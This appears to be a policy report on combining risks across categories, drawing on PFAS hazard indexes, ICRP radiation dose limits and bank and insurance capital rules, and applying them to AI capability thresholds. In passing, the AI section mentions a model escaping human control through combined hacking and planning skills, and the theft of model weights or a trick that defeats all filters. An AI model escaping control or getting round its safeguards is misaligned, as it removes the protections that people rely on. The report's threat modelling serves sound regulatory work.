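The most important objection comes from AWWA, a water industry association that is suing EPA over the rule. Its *Hazard Index for PFAS* points out that the four safe doses protect against different harms. Federal guidance recommends adding quotients only for chemicals with a common health outcome. Half the safe dose of a chemical that damages the liver and half the safe dose of one that damages the thyroid don't obviously add up to one full safe dose.

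This is why toxicologists often calculate a separate index for each organ. In EPA's example of a violation, PFHxS and PFBS together contribute 0.65 for the thyroid, PFNA contributes 0.4 for development, and HFPO-DA contributes 0.5 for the liver. None of these totals reaches 1, so the water would pass under separate indexes.

EPA replies that each chemical affects more than one part of the body. PFHxS and PFNA also harm the liver, but other harms appear at lower doses, so EPA based the safe doses on those harms. By policy, the agency assumes dose addition for chemicals with similar effects unless data show otherwise.

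The reply exposes a real mistake in the organ totals above, which leave PFHxS and PFNA out of the total for the liver. But it doesn't fully justify EPA's index either. A proper liver index would compare each chemical with the level that is safe *for the liver*. Suppose that level is 20 ng per litre for both PFHxS and PFNA. The liver index is then:

6.5/20 + 4/20 + 5/10 = 1.025

That is twice the first total for the liver, but well below the 1.55 that EPA calculated. So EPA's method is best seen as a cautious shortcut for when nobody has worked out safe levels for every organ.

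Some combinations show *synergy*, meaning they do more harm than either dose addition or independent action predicts. In a 1979 study of American insulation workers, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman found that asbestos alone multiplied the rate of death from lung cancer by about 5 and smoking alone by about 11. Together they multiplied it by about 53, so adding the two separate effects would badly underestimate the danger.

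However, smokers and insulation workers had large exposures, and synergy seems to be weaker at low doses. *Critical analysis of literature on low-dose synergy for use in screening chemical mixtures for risk assessment* (Boobis et al., 2011) found six studies with usable estimates, and in these the effect was never more than four times what an additive model predicted. Six studies aren't many, but they suggest that a large enough safety margin could cover most synergy in drinking water.

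The safe doses also have different safety margins. Regulators usually find a dose that has little or no effect in animals and divide it by a safety factor, which is larger when the evidence is poor. In its 2021 assessments, EPA divided by 3,000 for HFPO-DA but only 300 for PFBS. With a factor of 300, the safe level of HFPO-DA would be about ten times higher, and 5 ng per litre would add about 0.05 to the index instead of 0.5. A quotient can therefore be high because a chemical is dangerous or because scientists know little about it.

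Giving an uncertain danger a higher quotient is reasonable when deciding whether water is safe to drink, but less so when a water company is deciding which chemical to remove first. Toxicologists can avoid this problem by dividing each exposure by the dose found in the animal studies, adding the results, and applying one safety factor to the total.

### An index for an AI model

A regulator could calculate a hazard index for an AI model by testing it in three categories, each scored from 0 to 100.

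| Category | Score | Threshold | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Biological weapons | 45 | 60 | 0.75 |
| AI self-improvement | 28 | 70 | 0.40 |
| **Index** | | | **1.95** |

The model is below every threshold, but its index is nearly twice the limit toxicologists would use. This index means little, which the regulator should consider before blocking the model.

Toxicologists set the limit at 1 because, under dose addition, a mixture with an index of 1 should be about as harmful as a single chemical at its safe dose. There is no similar reason to think that a model at 80% of one threshold and 20% of another is as dangerous as one that reaches a single threshold. Almost every advanced model would also exceed the limit. Water can be free of PFBS, but a general-purpose model usually has some skill in everything, and a model at 40% of each of three thresholds has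 an index of 1.2. The regulator could raise the limit to 2 or 3, but either number would be a guess.

A bigger problem is that a model's capability is more like the strength of a poison than the dose. A dose is the amount of a chemical that reaches someone's body, so a lethal poison in a sealed drum has a hazard quotient of zero. Giving a model to five trusted testers exposes the public to much less danger than giving it to everyone, but the model's test scores are the same in both cases.

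The scores are also harder to add than nanograms because they lack a regular scale. Ten nanograms are twice as much as five, and zero means none of the chemical is there. Suppose the biology test is multiple-choice, with four answers to each question. A model that guesses will score about 25, so it makes sense to subtract 25 from both the score and the limit. The quotient then falls from 45/60 = 0.75 to 20/35 = 0.57, although the model hasn't changed.

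The regulator might instead measure cyber capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. If the threshold is 16 hours and the model can manage 8, the quotient is 0.5 when the regulator counts hours. AI researchers often count doublings, because task lengths have grown so quickly. Starting from one hour, the model has achieved three of the four doublings it needs, so the quotient is 0.75. Starting from one minute, it is 0.90. A separate threshold gives the same result on all of these scales, because 8 hours is always below 16. To add quotients, the regulator has to know how far the model is from the threshold, as well as which side it is on.

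Cyberattacks and biological attacks mostly cause different harms in different ways, so independent action is a better starting point than dose addition. Independent action requires a probability for each harm, which capability scores don't provide. The risk categories may also interact. A model might need both hacking skill and the ability to plan ahead to escape human control. A high score for one could then matter little without the other, and adding the scores would give the wrong answer.

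If the regulator had good risk estimates, it could solve some of these problems by dividing each estimate by its risk limit and adding the results. Suppose a model is expected to cause $400 million in losses a year, with a limit of $1 billion, and 7 deaths a year, with a limit of 10. The index is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and the model fails because this is above 1.

Like any pair of separate limits, these two imply a price for a death, which here is $100 million. If the regulator had allowed 20 deaths, the index would have been 0.75 and the model would have passed. A hazard index can therefore combine harms measured in different units, but the result depends on the judgements behind the limits. Adding the quotients is fair only if the regulator set the limits with similar care and caution.

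An AI hazard index would be more useful for deciding which models need a closer look. AWWA notes that EPA has used the chemical hazard index this way for decades in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. A high index would lead to more tests or an outside review, and a badly chosen scale would mostly waste some of the evaluators' time.

AI regulators could also copy EPA's rule for testing water, which wouldn't require adding anything up. If a model came close to one threshold, its developer would have to test it more often in every category. This makes sense for much the same reason as it does for PFAS, since a training method that improves a model's hacking may well improve its biology skills too.

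## Radiation limits that pair a weighted total with organ limits

Radiation, like PFAS, can harm several organs at once. Regulators set both a limit on a weighted total for the whole body and separate limits for the eyes, the skin, and the hands and feet. Nearly all countries follow the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, or ICRP, an independent charity founded in 1928. Its current general recommendations date from 2007.

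### Three kinds of dose

The *absorbed dose* is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. One joule per kilogram is one gray (Gy).

Some kinds of radiation cause more cancer than others for the same energy, so ICRP multiplies the dose an organ absorbs from each kind by a radiation weight. The weight is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. The sum of these weighted doses is the organ's *equivalent dose*, in sieverts (Sv). If someone's lungs absorb 1 milligray of alpha particles and 5 milligrays of gamma rays, the equivalent dose is (1 × 20) + (5 × 1) = 25 millisieverts (mSv).

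Organs also differ in how easily they develop cancer. To find the *effective dose*, E, ICRP multiplies the equivalent dose to each tissue, H, by a tissue weight, w, and adds the results:

E = (w₁ × H₁) + (w₂ × H₂) + … for every tissue on the list

| Tissue | Weight |
|---|---|
| Red bone marrow, colon, lungs, stomach, breasts | 0.12 each |
| Average of 13 other tissues, such as the heart and kidneys | 0.12 |
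| Ovaries or testes | 0.08 |
| Bladder, oesophagus, liver, thyroid | 0.04 each |
| Bone surface, brain, salivary glands, skin | 0.01 each |

The weights add up to 1, so a dose of 10 mSv to every organ is an effective dose of 10 mSv. If the lungs receive 25 mSv and no other organ is exposed, the effective dose is 25 × 0.12 = 3 mSv. ICRP treats that lung dose as roughly as harmful as 3 mSv to the whole body.

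### How ICRP chose the weights

ICRP first estimated how many extra cancers a given dose causes in each organ. Most of the evidence came from cancers recorded from 1958 to 1998 among survivors of the atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. ICRP halved most of the estimates, because the survivors received their dose all at once and slower doses seem to do less harm. It then adjusted for severity, using the proportion of cases that are fatal, the suffering of those who survive and the years of life lost. It did a similar calculation for hereditary disease.

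| Cancer | Extra cases per 10,000 people per sievert | Proportion fatal | Harm after adjusting for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 1,000 | 0.2% | 4 |
| Thyroid | 33 | 7% | 13 |
| Liver | 30 | 95% | 27 |
| Lung | 114 | 89% | 90 |

Skin cancer makes up more than half of the expected cases but less than 1% of the harm, a share that depends on a judgement about suffering. For most cancers, ICRP counts a nonfatal case as at least a tenth as bad as a fatal one. It set no such minimum for skin cancer, because the kind that radiation causes usually involves little pain and few lasting effects from treatment. With the usual minimum, the harm figure for skin would be about 104 instead of 4, higher than for lung cancer. Skin would then account for about 15% of the harm, and its weight would presumably be 0.12 or more.

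ICRP made other judgements when it rounded the results into four groups. It gave the thyroid about twice its calculated weight, because children are especially likely to develop thyroid cancer. It also gave the brain and salivary glands a weight of 0.01 each, although it couldn't calculate their risks separately.

### A dose that passes one limit and breaks another

The table shows the yearly limits that ICRP recommended in 2007.

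| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dose | 20 mSv on average over five years, and at most 50 in any one year | 1 mSv |
| Lens of the eye | 150 mSv | 15 mSv |
| Skin | 500 mSv | 50 mSv |
| Hands and feet | 500 mSv | No separate limit |

Suppose a worker's whole skin receives 600 mSv in a year from radiation too weak to reach deeper organs. The skin's weight is 0.01, so this adds only 6 mSv to the effective dose, well below the limit of 20. But 600 mSv is over the skin limit of 500, so the employer has broken the rules.

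The skin limit applies to every square centimetre, which matters when radiation hits only a small area. An adult has roughly 20,000 square centimetres of skin. If a patch of 100 square centimetres receives 600 mSv and the rest receives nothing, the average over the whole skin is 3 mSv, which raises the effective dose by 0.03 mSv. A dose large enough to burn the patch would also add little to the effective dose.

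ICRP needs both kinds of limit because radiation does two kinds of damage. Cancer can start with damage to the DNA of a single cell, so ICRP assumes that any dose adds risk in proportion to its size. It makes a similar assumption about hereditary disease. Burns and cataracts are *tissue reactions*, which appear only after radiation has killed or disabled many cells. ICRP judges that no tissue suffers a noticeable loss of function at doses up to about 100 milligrays.

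Risks that rise in proportion to the dose are easy to add. If each millisievert of effective dose adds the same risk, a worker who receives 3 mSv from one source and 2 mSv from another takes on the same added risk as from 5 mSv from a single source, regardless of any other doses. Tissue reactions don't add up across organs this way. A worker who receives half the dose that burns skin and half the dose that clouds the lens gets neither a burn nor a cataract.

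A limit on the total alone would allow the skin to receive 2,000 mSv a year, because the skin's weight of 0.01 reduces that to 20 mSv in the total. It would allow any dose to the lens of the eye, which isn't on the list of tissue weights. Limits for the skin and eyes alone would fail in other cases. A worker who breathes in radioactive dust might receive 200 mSv to the lungs and almost nothing elsewhere. That effective dose of 24 mSv is above the yearly average ICRP allows, but it breaks no organ limit.

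### The lens limit falls from 150 to 20

An organ limit depends on evidence about the dose at which damage begins. In 2007, ICRP kept the workers' limit for the lens of the eye at 150 mSv a year but noted that it expected new data. Four years later, it concluded that cataracts begin at much lower doses than it had thought. According to IRPA (2013), the international association of radiation protection professionals, the old threshold for cataracts that impair vision was 5 Gy for a single dose and more than 8 Gy for a dose spread over many exposures, and the new one was 0.5 Gy. ICRP therefore cut the workers' limit to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

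For X-rays, 0.5 Gy equals 500 mSv. A worker who received the old limit every year would have reached the new threshold in a little over three years. At the new limit of 20 mSv a year, it would take 25 years, so a worker who received the full limit throughout a 40-year career would still exceed the threshold.

ICRP defines the threshold for practical purposes as the dose at which 1% of people develop the condition, so the new limit still leaves some risk of cataracts. This makes the contrast between tissue reactions and cancer less sharp than it first appears.

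IRPA reported that radiation protection professionals had concerns about how to put the change into practice. Japan amended its regulations in 2021, ten years after ICRP's decision, according to its Ministry of the Environment.

ICRP also wants to stop using equivalent dose for organ limits. The radiation weights in an equivalent dose reflect how much cancer each kind of radiation causes rather than how effectively it causes tissue reactions. Alpha particles, for example, have a weight of 20 but are less than 20 times as effective at causing tissue reactions. In 2007, ICRP accepted this mismatch because it made the limits stricter than necessary. The current limits can stay, however, until ICRP issues new general recommendations.

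### How solid are the weights?

The tissue weights are averages for both sexes and all ages, although the risk of breast cancer, for instance, is far higher for women. ICRP warns against using effective dose to estimate the risk to a particular person.

The weights also depend on how ICRP applied Japanese results to other countries. Stomach cancer was about 12 times as common in Japan as in the US. If radiation multiplies the existing rate, a given dose will cause about 12 times as many extra stomach cancers in Japan as in the US. If radiation adds a fixed number of cases, the same dose will cause the same number of extra cases in both countries. ICRP had little evidence to decide between these assumptions, so it gave them equal weight.

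*Radiation detriment calculation methodology*, a summary of ICRP's later review of its own method, finds that sex, age at exposure, the proportion of cancers that are fatal and the correction for slow doses all have a substantial effect on the results. In a webinar on the review, Zhang defines "substantial" as a change of at least a factor of two. Vaillant and colleagues want ICRP to update its figures for survival and quality of life. A cancer that becomes less deadly as treatment improves should count for less, even if radiation causes just as many cases.

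The weights changed a lot between the 1990 and 2007 recommendations. Breast cancer's share of the total harm rose from 5% to 14%, while hereditary disease's share fell from 18% to 4%. A regulator can tolerate errors of this size if the limits are cautious, but the errors would matter more in a close comparison between two doses to different organs.

### The dispute over low doses

The effective dose also depends on the *linear no-threshold model*, the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero. ICRP considers this prudent but doubts that anyone will be able to prove it. If 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, this would cause 5 fatal cancers at ICRP's rate of about 5% per sievert. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point anyway, or 4,000 people in a group this size, and that number would typically vary by about 50 through chance alone, so researchers could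 not detect the extra 5.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the US, to reconsider the model. The Idaho National Laboratory published a review that year, which Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) describes. The lab's researchers found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. They recommended yearly limits of 50 mSv for workers, which is already the US limit, and 5 mSv for the public, five times the current one. Their finding is consistent with low doses being harmless, but also with low doses causing too few cancers for studies to detect.

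Devanney argues in *Reconsidering LNT* that the linear model ignores DNA repair, and that the timing of a dose matters as well as its size. ICRP allows for timing by halving its risk estimate for slow doses, but it still assumes that risk is proportional to dose. The NRC, in a passage Devanney quotes, answers that repair could create a threshold only if it were "totally effective" at low doses.

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed to keep both the model and the existing dose limits. It acknowledged the model's limitations at very low doses but had found no suitable alternative. The proposal (NRC, 2026) would drop the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when those doses are already within the limits. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares the rule to telling drivers to obey the speed limit and also to go as slowly as is reasonable, according to Texas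 Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that without the rule, companies will lose an incentive to protect people. The change could take effect in early 2027.

The nuclear industry wants to go further. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the World Nuclear Association sees a "double standard" because regulators control even tiny doses from planned human activities but not doses from food or airline flights.

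If the critics are right about a threshold, adding doses across organs would make much less sense. For example, if radiation caused no cancer in organs that received less than 100 mSv, a person who received 60 mSv to the lungs and 60 mSv to the colon would be in no danger, but the effective dose would still be 14.4 mSv. Regulators would still have to add repeated doses to the *same* organ, since two doses of 60 mSv to the lungs might together exceed the threshold.

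### Which AI harms add up?

The EU's Code of Practice also pairs a limit on each AI risk with a decision about overall risk, but it doesn't specify which risks can be added together. One approach, based on radiation protection, is to add up the harms that grow steadily with exposure and set a separate limit for any harm that begins only above a certain level.

Ordinary online fraud probably belongs in a total. If a model helps thousands of criminals write more convincing emails, each additional use adds a little harm, regardless of what the other criminals do. A regulator could add up the expected losses across users, and perhaps across developers. ICRP's public limit of 1 mSv covers all regulated sources together, so ICRP recommends a lower cap for each source, such as about 0.3 mSv for waste disposal. AI developers set thresholds for their own models, but the public is exposed to every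 developer's models. If ten companies each stay just below an acceptable level of risk, the combined risk could be almost ten times that level. It would be lower if the same criminals used whichever model was best.

Harm from biological weapons looks more like a tissue reaction. Someone who can complete only four of the five steps needed to make a virus still can't make one. A model's help with those four steps therefore adds little danger, but help with the fifth might add a great deal.

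However, different people get stuck at different steps. If a thousand people are trying, a model that helps a little with every step may allow a few more of them to succeed. The danger from the whole group could then rise gradually as the model improves, even though each person either succeeds or fails. This is a reason to include biological risk in a total as well as giving it a separate limit. ICRP does the same with skin, which has a tissue weight to account for cancer risk and its own limit to prevent burns.

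AI regulators should set each separate limit well below their best guess of where serious harm begins. ICRP's old threshold for cataracts was at least ten times too high, despite decades of medical evidence.

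## Bank capital rules and whether risks should be added or offset

Financial regulators have an advantage over radiation regulators because the losses they worry about are already measured in a common unit, money. They still disagree about how to combine risks, because losses from different risks may or may not occur in the same year. International bank rules mostly add the risks up, while EU insurance rules let companies hold less capital if they have several different risks.

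### One buffer for every kind of loss

A bank's *capital* is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid everyone it owed. Suppose a bank has lent out €100 million, of which €92 million came from depositors and €8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. A €10 million loss would wipe out the capital and leave the bank €2 million short of what it owes its depositors.

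The international minimum comes from the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*. The committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors, and national regulators write its standards into their own rules. A bank's capital must be at least 8% of its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The bank calculates this total in three parts:

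- **Credit risk:** borrowers may not repay.
- **Market risk:** prices, interest rates or exchange rates may move against the bank.
- **Operational risk:** the bank may lose money through human error, system failures, fraud, natural disasters or lawsuits.

It then adds the three. If they come to €62 million, €2 million and €12 million, the total is €76 million and the bank needs at least €6.1 million of capital. A single total makes sense here because a euro of capital can absorb a loss of any kind.

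Before a bank can add its risks, it has to measure them over the same period. Banks usually measure market risk over days and credit risk over a year. According to *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks*, a 2009 report from the Bank for International Settlements, banks typically scale up the risk measured over the shorter period. One common method multiplies the loss by the square root of how many times longer the new period is. A year of 250 trading days is 25 times as long as 10 trading days, so a possible loss of €1 million over 10 days is multiplied by five, to €5 million over a year.

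### The insurance formula

The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as Solvency II, requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer first works out how much capital it would need for each risk alone. It then combines the results with this formula:

Total = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ Corrᵢⱼ × SCRᵢ × SCRⱼ)

SCRᵢ is the capital requirement for risk i, and Corrᵢⱼ is the *correlation* between risks i and j. A correlation of 1 means the two risks always rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no tendency to do so. The sum covers every pair of risks, including each risk paired with itself, which has a correlation of 1.

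Suppose an insurer needs €60 million for market risk, €30 million for life insurance and €20 million for health insurance. Simple addition gives €110 million. If every correlation is 0.25, the formula gives:

√(60² + 30² + 20² + 2 × 0.25 × (60 × 30 + 60 × 20 + 30 × 20)) = √6,700 = about 82

The insurer therefore gets a *diversification credit* of €28 million. The credit depends heavily on the correlations.

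| Correlation between every pair | Total (€ million) | Reduction from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 82 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 16% |
| 1 | 110 | None |

The directive's own matrix covers five risks: market, default by the companies an insurer deals with, life, health, and non-life (such as car and home insurance). Most of the correlations are 0.25, but the correlation is 0.5 between default and non-life, and 0 between non-life and either life or health. *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010), a report by the Joint Forum, a former group of banking, insurance and securities supervisors, points out that operational risk gets no credit for diversification, so insurers add it in full.

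### Why give a discount?

Each of the three requirements in the example covers a loss so large that it occurs only once in 200 years. If the risks are unrelated, all three losses will occur in the same year only once in 8 million years. An insurer that holds the full €110 million is preparing for that year, and its customers will probably pay for it through higher premiums.

A discount also rewards companies for spreading their risks. Suppose the insurer shifts €10 million of risk from its investments to health insurance, so that its requirements are €50 million, €30 million and €30 million. The sum is still €110 million, but the formula's total falls from €82 million to €79 million. Under simple addition, the insurer would gain nothing by relying less on the stock market.

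### Why distrust the discount?

A correlation usually describes how risks behave on average, but capital is meant to cover the worst years. CEIOPS (2010), the committee of European insurance supervisors that advised on the details of Solvency II, cites the financial crisis as an example. Property prices, share prices and the extra interest that risky borrowers pay had not been strongly connected in good times. Then, within two years, all three moved sharply against insurers, and each made the others worse.

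CEIOPS suggests that it may be better to ask how likely one risk is to be at its worst when the other already is. If two unrelated risks each cause terrible losses one year in 200, both will do so in the same year once in 40,000 years on average. If terrible losses from one risk mean a 50% chance of terrible losses from the other, that rises to once in 400 years.

Even for unrelated risks, a correlation of 0 can give the wrong total. In an example from CEIOPS, scaled up to round numbers, an insurer has two independent risks and has bought reinsurance that caps its loss on each at €20 million. Each risk reaches its cap in about one year in 50, so the insurer needs €20 million for each. With a correlation of 0, the formula gives €28 million. A simulation gives about €34 million, which the formula matches only with a correlation of 0.445. With a higher cap, the right correlation could be negative.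 The correlations in the matrix therefore partly correct for the formula's errors, so a regulator can't simply take them from the data.

There is also little data for estimating correlations. With 20 years of annual results, an estimated correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true figure could easily be 0.05 or 0.45. An insurer that argued for 0.15 instead of 0.25 throughout the example above would save about €4.5 million, and nobody could prove the lower figure wrong. BIS notes that some banks base their correlations on expert judgement or consultants' benchmarks.

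The Joint Forum interviewed financial firms and supervisors in 2009 and found that supervisors accepted that diversification was real but doubted that firms could measure it. It warned that firms have a stronger motive to claim every possible credit for diversification when their capital requirements depend on their own models. Firms also told the group that the measured benefit depends on how they divide their risks into categories, even though this doesn't change the risks. However, the group found no evidence that the models had contributed to any failures during the crisis.

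### When the whole is riskier than the sum

Adding risks can underestimate the total, and in some cases the true risk is several times higher than the sum. Adding looks like the safe choice when correlations are so hard to estimate. BIS explains that it is equivalent to assuming every correlation is 1, and that people typically regard the result as an upper bound.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction*, explain why. If a bank owns two separate groups of assets, any sensible measure of their combined risk will be no higher than the sum of their individual risks. But market risk and credit risk are two causes of loss, and both can affect the same asset. Adding them is guaranteed to be cautious only if the bank can divide its portfolio into one part that depends only on market conditions and another that depends only on borrowers.

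The main example is a loan in a foreign currency. Many households in Austria and in central and eastern Europe took out such mortgages because interest rates were lower abroad. Suppose an Austrian household owes Swiss francs worth €10,000 and can afford to repay up to €12,000.

| What happens | Household owes | Household can pay | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income falls by 15% | €10,000 | €10,200 | €0 |
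| The franc rises by 15% | €11,500 | €12,000 | €0 |
| Both | €11,500 | €10,200 | €1,300 |

An analyst who studies credit risk with the exchange rate fixed finds no loss, and a colleague who studies the exchange rate with incomes fixed also finds none, so their results add up to zero.

To see how much this matters, Breuer and colleagues simulated 100 such loans of €10,000 each over one year, using 100,000 combinations of economic growth, interest rates and exchange rates. Each borrower had a 2% chance of default, equivalent to a B+ credit rating. The table shows how much capital the bank would need to cover the average result in the worst 10%, 1% or 0.1% of cases.

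| Cases | Market risk alone | Credit risk alone | Sum | Both together | Both ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | €1,102 | €795 | €1,897 | €2,711 | 1.4 |
| Worst 1% | €1,641 | €1,523 | €3,164 | €11,201 | 3.5 |
| Worst 0.1% | €2,032 | €2,257 | €4,289 | €32,568 | 7.6 |

The gap grows in the worst cases, which capital is meant to cover. It also depends on how much borrowers can initially afford. The ratio for the worst 1% falls from 3.5 to 1.8 if they can afford €13,000 instead of €12,000, and rises to 19.5 if they can afford only €11,000. Rising interest rates increase what borrowers owe on ordinary loans in euros, so these loans show the same effect, but it is weaker, with ratios between 1.25 and 2.75.

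The amounts are less alarming than these ratios. The study assumes a minimum capital requirement of 8%, which is €80,000 on loans of €1 million. That is more than twice what the bank needs in the worst 0.1% of cases. A generous flat requirement would therefore have covered a danger that the detailed calculation missed, at least in this simulation. Its data ended in 2005, before the financial crisis pushed up the franc.

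Breuer, Jandacka and colleagues accept in *Does adding up of economic capital for market- and credit risk* (2010), the journal version of the study, that separating the risks can produce an overestimate as well as an underestimate. Alessandri and Drehmann (2009) found an overestimate when they studied interest rates and defaults together. Hartmann, Kwast and Praet explain in *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk* (2009) that a rise in interest rates causes more defaults and at first squeezes a bank's profits, because its own borrowing costs rise faster than the rates it charges. Over time, the bank can charge its customers more and recover some of the loss.

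Hartmann and colleagues summarised work for the Basel Committee that appeared as *Findings on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009). They favour measuring the two risks together, starting with each loan, but acknowledge that this requires a lot of data and expensive computer systems. A bank that can't afford this at least needs to know whether its risks can affect the same loans.

### Crude backstops

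Bank regulators also guard against bad risk estimates with deliberately simple rules. One is the *output floor*, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank also calculates its risk-weighted assets by the regulator's standard method, and the total it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the result.

In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's own methods produce the total of 76 used earlier, while the standard method produces 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank has to use 101.5 instead of 76. Much of the gap comes from one class of assets, which the bank's model puts at 5 and the standard method at 32.

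The floor reduces a bank's incentive to understate its risk estimates, but also its incentive to improve them. The bank could raise its figure for that class from 5 to 30 without increasing its capital requirement, because its total would still be below the floor. For the same reason, a real reduction in risk that the standard method didn't recognise wouldn't lower the requirement. And since the floor applies only to the total, a bank with high estimates for other classes could keep an implausibly low estimate for one class without triggering the floor.

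The *leverage ratio* is cruder still, because it ignores risk weights. Under the Basel rules, a bank's highest-quality capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, whether they are government bonds or loans to struggling companies. A bank can't lower this requirement by judging its assets to be safe. But a bank limited by the leverage ratio has a reason to replace safe assets with riskier ones that pay more and need no extra capital.

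That problem led US regulators to loosen their version. They had expected the largest banking groups to hold a fixed 2% on top of the 3% minimum. In November 2025, they replaced the fixed 2% with half of the capital surcharge each group already faces for its importance to the financial system, effective April 2026. They wanted the ratio to work as a backstop again, without discouraging banks from low-risk business such as trading government bonds. Since 2010, US law has also had a stricter counterpart to the output floor, which bars large banks from using their own models to go below the requirement the general rules would set.

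### AI risks with one cause

Bank regulators need a total across risks because the same capital has to cover every loss. AI safeguards mostly don't work like this, since a better biology filter doesn't reduce the damage from a cyberattack. The closest parallel to capital would be money set aside to compensate victims, which could pay for harm of any kind. To decide how much to set aside, a regulator would have to estimate how much harm could happen at once.

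A diversification discount would be hard to justify in that estimate. Insurers have decades of claims to learn from, yet their regulators still had to adjust the correlations by judgement. Nobody has a comparable record for severe AI harms, and some causes would affect every category of harm at once. If someone steals a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so the protections against biological and cyber misuse disappear together.

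Suppose a developer expects its model to be stolen once in 50 years, and expects the theft to cause 500 deaths through cyberattacks and 700 through biological weapons. A regulator limits any single event to 1,000 deaths in each category. The model stays within both limits, although one theft would kill 1,200 people.

Adding the expected deaths, 10 a year from cyber and 14 from biology, still gives the correct total of 24 despite the shared cause, provided that each team's estimate includes the possibility of theft. But the teams might leave it out because they regard theft as the security team's responsibility.

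Teams can make the same mistake as the two bank analysts if each assumes the others' part of the problem stays fixed. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to get dangerous help from a model. Its filter lets 1% through, and 1% of those lead to an attack, for an average of 0.1 attacks a year. The table shows what happens if the developer releases a more capable model, if the filter fails, or both.

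| | Requests that get through | Chance that help leads to an attack | Attacks per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | – |
| More capable model | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Filter fails | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Both | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 49.9 |

The capability team reports an increase of 0.4 and the safeguards team an increase of 9.9, which add up to 10.3. The real increase is almost five times as large, because the two changes multiply. A single harm here has two causes, and each is much worse when the other is present. This is a separate problem from dose addition in chemical mixtures.

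A regulator could avoid both mistakes by adding up harms within a scenario. The Joint Forum describes how Swiss insurers must work through scenarios that their regulator specifies and include the results in their capital requirement. An AI regulator could similarly require every developer to consider the theft of its most capable model, or a trick that defeats all its filters. The biology and cyber specialists would each estimate the harm in their own field under the same conditions, and someone else could add the results without having to guess how the harms are correlated. The estimates would still be rough, and the exercise would miss any cause the regulator hadn't listed.

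A rule like the output floor could limit the effect of a developer's optimistic risk estimates. If the regulator's standard method predicted 20 deaths a year and the developer's own model predicted 4, a 72.5% floor would require the developer to plan for 14.5. But AI regulators don't have the standard method this would require.

They could copy the leverage ratio sooner, for instance by requiring strong protection against theft for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, however risky its developer thinks it is. This rule would cover some harmless models, as any compute threshold does, and like the leverage ratio, it would give developers no credit for making a model safer. But it would still protect the public if a developer had underestimated several dangers for the same reason.

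## Making AI thresholds equally strict across domains

A regulator that makes every developer plan for the same theft still has to decide how much harm to accept in each domain. When agencies decide this separately for each danger, the results can be very unequal. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues compared 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States, using figures from existing economic analyses that they adjusted, where they could, to a common method. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

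At those prices, the money that saved one year of life through toxin control could have saved almost 150 through medicine. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because rules on toxic chemicals can also prevent illness and protect wildlife, and the list includes proposals as well as measures in force. Still, it is hard to believe anyone would have chosen a gap that large.

AI developers could end up with similar gaps if each team sets the threshold for its own domain. The natural remedy is to make the thresholds equally strict, but "equally strict" can mean several incompatible things.

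### What "equally strict" can mean

Suppose a regulator has one threshold for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks. The table uses invented figures to show how much danger a model would add if it were exactly at each threshold.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest disaster that counts | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Added chance of a disaster per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
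| Average deaths in a disaster | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths added per year | 1 | 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 5 | 2,000 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 200 million |

The thresholds have the same severity floor and allow the same probability of disaster. But the biological threshold allows 50 times as many expected deaths, because a typical biological disaster kills far more people. The regulator could make the expected deaths equal by cutting the allowed chance of a biological disaster to 1 in 5 million a year, but the probabilities would then differ.

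Equal uplift would be a much worse rule here, because the same small amount of help adds more risk when more people are trying. If a model could raise each attempt's chance of success by 1 in 500,000 in both domains, the 2,000 cyber attempts would add a 1 in 250 chance of disaster every year.

Equal safety margins cause a different problem, because they give less protection in the domain with the less accurate test. Suppose evaluators require a score at least 10 points below the threshold in both domains, and the typical error is 10 points on the biology test but only 4 on the cyber test. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that just meets the requirement has about a 16% chance of actually being over the biological threshold, but less than a 1% chance of being over the cyber one. To make the chance 5% in both domains, evaluators would need margins of about 16 points for biology and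 7 points for cyber.

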